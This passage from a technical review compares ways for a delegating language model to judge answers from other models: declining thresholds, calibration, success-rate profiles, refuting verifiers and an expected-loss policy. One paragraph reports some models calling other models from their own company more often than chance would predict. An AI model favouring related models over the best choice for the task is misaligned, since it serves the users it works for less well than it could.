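Zheng and colleagues counted AutoMix's self-checking as equivalent to generating a full answer, but counted declining as equivalent to generating nothing. That seems fair if a model declines in three words. They also tested how well a 7-billion-parameter model could judge which questions to answer, using a set of which it could answer exactly half. Its decision to answer or decline was correct for 80 per cent of the questions, compared with 71 per cent for a separate model of similar size trained to predict whether the first model would answer correctly.

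But DiSRouter's threshold ignores q₂. With α at 0.5, a model with a 65 per cent chance of being right will decline even if the next model has only a 50 per cent chance. The largest model has to answer whatever reaches it, so a question too hard for every model still goes to the most expensive one.

Trained models also do not behave exactly as the formula predicts. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the models on examples that used a lower threshold, 50 per cent when α was 0.5. Raising it to 71 per cent should have increased costs by making the models decline more often. Instead, the average cost fell from 0.52 to 0.32.

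Cascades look weaker on longer tasks. *Uno-Orchestra* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested AutoMix and xRouter with newer models on 13 benchmarks, some of which require many steps of tool use. AutoMix averaged about 40 per cent and xRouter about 53 per cent. Both were competitors to the paper's own system, so their settings may not have been the most favourable.

### Confidence from the downstream model

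Declining to answer is a yes-or-no form of reported confidence. A downstream model could also report its confidence as a percentage with each answer, and the program would correct that percentage using past results. If only 70 per cent of the answers reported at "90 per cent" had been right, the program would treat the next such answer as 70 per cent likely to be right and compare that figure with its threshold.

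This correction can fix a consistent exaggeration in reported confidence, but only if that confidence varies with accuracy. A correction based on easier questions would also be badly wrong on Humanity's Last Exam, where Gemini 3 Flash was far too confident.

Training can reward a model for reporting uncertainty. If declining to answer earned nothing, even a wild guess would earn more on average, so Zheng and colleagues rewarded declining as well. But the models' training in recognising their limits carried over only partly to new benchmarks. With α at 0.5, DiSRouter reached 77 per cent of the utility of perfect routing on the benchmarks used in training, and 67 per cent on three others.

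Better calibration can't correct a mistake in the delegated question, because the downstream model's confidence applies only to the question it received. When GPT-5 requested the release year of the song "The Night We Met" instead of the novel, the downstream model could have had full and justified confidence in the answer 2015. Including the user's original wording in the call would give the downstream model a chance to detect the mistake.

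### Records of past performance

A record of how often each downstream model has been right would provide the accuracy figure that the Bayesian rule needs. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *DecisionBench* whether such records help models choose which other model to call. They first ran 11 models from seven companies on a fifth of the tasks in three benchmarks. The models then worked on the remaining tasks and could call one another.

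The researchers wrote three kinds of profile for each model. The first summarised public sources, such as leaderboards and the companies' own descriptions. The second gave the model's success rates on the earlier tasks, broken down by skill. The third contained summaries of those tasks by two judge models. The profiles were in the delegating model's prompt, and it could also look them up with a tool. In one condition, the success rates were available only through the tool.

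A program scored each call by labelling the current work with one of seven skills, such as numerical computation, and checking whether the delegating model had called the model with the best earlier success rate on that skill.

| Information about the other models | Calls scored | Calls to the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% |
| Public sources, in the prompt | 227 | 7.5% |
| Success rates, in the prompt | 250 | 20.8% |
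| Judges' summaries, in the prompt | 233 | 15.5% |
| Success rates, only through the tool | 122 | 29.5% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that how the information arrives matters more than what it contains. The evidence for this is thin. With so few calls, the gap between 20.8 and 29.5 per cent could be due to chance. The scoring also favours profiles with success rates, because it uses those rates to define the best model. A profile based on public sources could lead to a good model and still count as wrong.

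The tool also didn't increase the number of calls to the best model. The delegating models called it about 48 times when given only names and about 36 times when they could look up success rates through the tool. The best model's share of calls rose because calls to other models fell from 291 to 86.

Better choices barely changed the final results. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require research and tools, models averaged 40.7 per cent with names only and 40.8 per cent with the tool. Models made at most 0.41 calls per task, so even perfect choices would have affected few answers. Gao and colleagues estimate that sending every GAIA task to the best model for it would have raised the score to 67.5 per cent.

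Some models favoured others from the same company. GPT-5.5 called other OpenAI models 3.65 times as often as expected by chance, though it made only 52 calls. Gemini 3 Flash called other Google models 1.48 times as often as expected, over 594 calls. Anthropic's models showed no such preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro called other Google models less often than expected. The favouritism resembles self-preference in choosing which model to call, but models from every company sent a large share of their calls to Google and Anthropic models, so differences in model quality may explain part of it.

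A program could use DecisionBench's profiles to decide whether to adopt a delegated answer, although DecisionBench doesn't measure whether the delegating model does so. According to its profile, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 9 of 11 tasks that involved following a company's policies and 12 of 22 that involved long inputs, so it might be sensible to accept its answers about policies and check those based on long inputs. With only 11 policy tasks, though, its true success rate on them could be anywhere from about 52 to 95 per cent. The profile may also overstate its success on delegated questions if models mostly delegate the hardest questions of each kind.

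A model's name also works as a crude and expensive record. Cui and colleagues hid the names of the downstream models from their router during training and reshuffled the labels for every question. When they revealed the names, accuracy rose by less than one point in each subject area, but the cost per question rose from 16 to 82 cents.

### A verifier that tries to refute the answer

*ODSA* adds a check when the delegating model accepts an answer. This model never works on the problem itself. It can only ask a worker for a new attempt using a particular approach, ask a worker to compare several attempts and write a better one, or accept an attempt.

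When the delegating model accepts an attempt, the program calls a verifier, which receives the problem and the proposed answer but not the reasoning behind it. The verifier is instructed to assume that the answer is wrong and look for the reason. Given x² + 2x + 1 = 0 and the answer x = 1, it could substitute 1 into the equation, get 4 instead of 0, and reply with x = −1. That reply becomes another candidate rather than automatically replacing the accepted answer, and the delegating model decides what to do next. If the verifier finds no error, the program returns the accepted answer.

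The delegating model starts with a budget of 20 worker calls. Once it has used them, it can only accept an answer. If the verifier disputes an accepted answer, the budget resets to 20, on the assumption that the problem needs more work. To prevent endless disputes, the system allows five acceptances and doesn't check the fifth. Four disputes could therefore allow up to 100 worker calls on one problem, although the delegating model usually stops well before its budget runs out.

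Meng and Zhang tested the contribution of the check by removing it and repeating 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam three times with each model:

| Model | Accuracy with check | Accuracy without | Cost with check | Cost without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.7% | 64.0% | 4.6 cents | 2.2 cents |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.0% | 46.0% | 4.4 cents | 2.6 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75.3% | 72.0% | 15.7 cents | 11.7 cents |

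Across all 450 runs, the check produced six more right answers and cost about 12 dollars, or roughly 2 dollars per extra right answer. This small gain may be due to chance, since each change in accuracy was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Much of the cost probably comes from the additional attempts that follow a dispute, not from the verifier.

The effect was probably small partly because the same model acted as worker, verifier and delegating model. Meng and Zhang chose this design so that a stronger critic couldn't account for any improvement, but it also makes the verifier likely to repeat the worker's mistakes. The paper doesn't give the share of right answers or the share of wrong answers that the verifier approved, which a developer would need to calculate whether the check is worth its price.

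ODSA's delegating model always selects the final answer, but it often selects a synthesis by another model. Between 49 and 77 per cent of the final answers came from workers that had compared earlier attempts and written a new answer, while at most 12 per cent were the verifier's own. When at least one candidate was right, the system returned a right answer about 81 per cent of the time.

### Sending evidence with the answer

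A downstream model can also send information that helps the delegating model judge its answer. In a modest version of this, Stojanovska and colleagues told the downstream models to report any web pages they couldn't open, then repeated the questions about economic growth in 2025 with two models.

| Share of growth figures right | Without failure reports | With failure reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, optional delegation | 43% | 51% |
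| GPT-5, forced delegation | 35% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS, optional delegation | 70% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS, forced delegation | 73% | 64% |

GPT-5 improved but remained far below the 89 per cent it reached when it searched for itself, and GPT-OSS got worse. The test used only 30 prompts, each about four countries, and each of the original figures had a margin of error of about 10 points either way. But each model's results changed in the same direction in both set-ups, so chance may not fully explain the changes.

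A failure report has limited value because it shows only that a page was unavailable, not whether the answer is right. The delegating model still couldn't open any page itself, so it could only ask again. GPT-OSS might also have rejected good answers because they came with a failure report, but the experiment didn't test this.

A separate instruction not to repeat equivalent searches also had little effect. The share of repeated searches fell from 19.4 to 17.7 per cent for Qwen and rose from 4.4 to 6.6 per cent for GPT-5.

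Stojanovska and colleagues also considered telling the delegating model always to accept what it receives. Under that rule, GPT-OSS would have accepted the correct date of *A Gathering of Shadows* instead of rejecting it. They argue that the rule wouldn't work in general because downstream models also return wrong answers, for example when several books share a title. The delegating model therefore has to distinguish reliable information from unsupported assumptions.

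Their own figures support the argument, because most of the answers the delegating models challenged were wrong. If the models always accepted delegated answers, they would keep the few right ones but lose any chance of correcting the rest.

Sending the downstream model's complete record of searches would preserve the evidence but fill the delegating model's context, which delegation is partly meant to avoid. As a compromise for questions with short answers, *ODSA* uses an extra model call to condense each worker's reasoning into numbered steps, normally under 700 words in total, and mark any unsupported claim as "(asserted)". When the downstream model guessed 1913 for *The Calamity Club*, a similar label could have helped by giving GPT-5 a reason to ask for a source.

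### Training a model to select

The small router in *Uno-Orchestra*, which starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as xRouter does, shows how much demonstrations can help. Cui and colleagues first trained it on 61,201 successful runs by stronger models, which raised its average score across the 13 benchmarks from 48.1 to 61.3 per cent. Reinforcement learning on 2,976 harder questions then raised the score to 77.0 per cent.

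Only 4.4 per cent of the demonstrations showed the router making a new plan after a failed check, yet reinforcement learning increased this behaviour most. A small share of demonstrations might also be enough for reinforcement learning to increase selection, provided that selecting then earns a higher reward than rewriting.

Such demonstrations should also teach the model when to select. Developers could take questions with known answers, collect one delegated answer to each, and try both selecting that answer and synthesizing a new one from it. They would keep the selection where the delegated answer was right and the synthesis where rewriting had corrected a wrong one. If both were right, they could keep whichever took less compute. Without that last step, the examples would show that selection can succeed but would not train the model to prefer it.

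The same comparison is useful during reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, explains that ordinary training runs can't show the effect of a decision unless both options occur in comparable situations. Cui and colleagues tried training in which several attempts share a beginning and then branch. To train the decision to adopt a delegated answer, the attempts could branch when that answer arrives, with some forwarding it and others rewriting it.

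Even then, selection and synthesis would earn equal rewards whenever both were right, unless the reward penalized the delegating model's own tokens. The penalty would need to be small. In the earlier xRouter example, a right answer after a call costing 0.1 earned 0.8. Suppose the penalty lowers this to 0.79 for synthesis and leaves it at 0.8 for selection. If synthesis is right 90 per cent of the time, it earns 0.711 on average, and selection earns more as long as it is right at least 88.9 per cent of the time. The router would therefore learn to give up about one point of accuracy to avoid rewriting. If the penalty lowered the reward for synthesis to 0.7, the router would give up as much as 11 points.

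No trained system seems to have learned to select in this sense, and most have had no opportunity to:

- The router in *Uno-Orchestra* has to write the final answer itself, because its set of permitted outputs doesn't include returning a stored answer. Its reward, like xRouter's, counts only the cost of calls to other models.
- The delegating model in *E³-Orch* (2026) combines its downstream models' results and then either continues or ends with a final answer.
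- *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), which concerns formal planning problems, trains a model on successful runs to name the agent that should act next. It chooses among agents, not among finished answers.
- Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has a trained delegating model too. According to the survey, its reward has one term for performance, one for working in parallel and one for finishing, but none for how it uses the answers.

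The survey found no method, as of May 2026, that used reinforcement learning to train the decision about when to stop. This gap is relevant to adopting a delegated answer because selecting an answer is also a decision to stop.

### A worked policy

A developer could combine these signals in a simple policy. The policy first checks whether the delegated answer covers the user's whole question in a suitable language and format. If it doesn't, the policy rules out selection. Otherwise, it estimates the expected loss from each option and chooses the option with the lowest.

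Let L be the loss from a wrong answer, a the chance that the delegated answer is right, and r and d the repair and damage rates. With c for the cost of each step, the expected losses from selection and synthesis are

$$\text{selection} = L(1-a) + c_{\text{sel}}$$

$$\text{synthesis} = L\,[(1-a)(1-r) + ad] + c_{\text{syn}}$$

With a further check, a verifier examines the answer. The program selects the answer if the verifier approves it, and otherwise selects the answer of a second downstream model. If the verifier approves a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share R of all answers, and the second model gets a share e of the rejected questions right, the expected loss is

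$$\text{check} = L\,[f(1-a) + (1-e)R] + c_{\text{ver}} + R\,c_{2} + c_{\text{sel}}$$

Suppose a wrong answer costs 100 cents, selection 0.2, synthesis 4, the verifier 3 and the second model 10. The verifier approves 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, and the second model gets 75 per cent of the rejected questions right. The table shows the expected loss in cents for three invented questions:

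| Question | a | r | d | Selection | Synthesis | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of a well-known novel | 95% | 10% | 1% | 5.20 | 9.45 | 9.25 |
| Growth rate of a small economy | 80% | 10% | 2% | 20.20 | 23.60 | 16.90 |
| Summary of a contract the delegating model has also read | 60% | 60% | 2% | 40.20 | 21.20 | 27.10 |

Under this policy, the delegating model relays the year, checks the growth rate and rewrites the summary. Synthesis works best for the summary because the delegating model has the contract and can correct most of the errors. If it could do as well without the delegated summary, it should answer directly next time instead of delegating.

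The policy checks the growth rate if the answer's estimated accuracy is below about 87 per cent, and otherwise selects an answer without checking. A moderate error in the estimate does little harm. For example, if the policy assumed 80 per cent and the true accuracy was 90, it would waste 1.6 cents on an unnecessary check.

The verifier's quality matters more. If it approved 60 per cent of wrong answers instead of 30, checking the growth rate would cost 20.80 cents, slightly more than selection. The cost of a wrong answer also matters. If a wrong growth rate cost only 10 cents, selection would cost 2.20 cents and checking 6.55.

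The developer can estimate a from past results, corrected where possible using the downstream model's reported confidence. To measure r and d, the developer has to let the delegating model rewrite a set of answers whose correctness is known. This takes a lot of questions. If the downstream model answers 200 questions and is right 80 per cent of the time, only 40 answers are wrong, and a repair rate of 10 per cent means just 4 repairs.

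The program around the delegating model should do the calculation, since models often fail to act on their own estimates.
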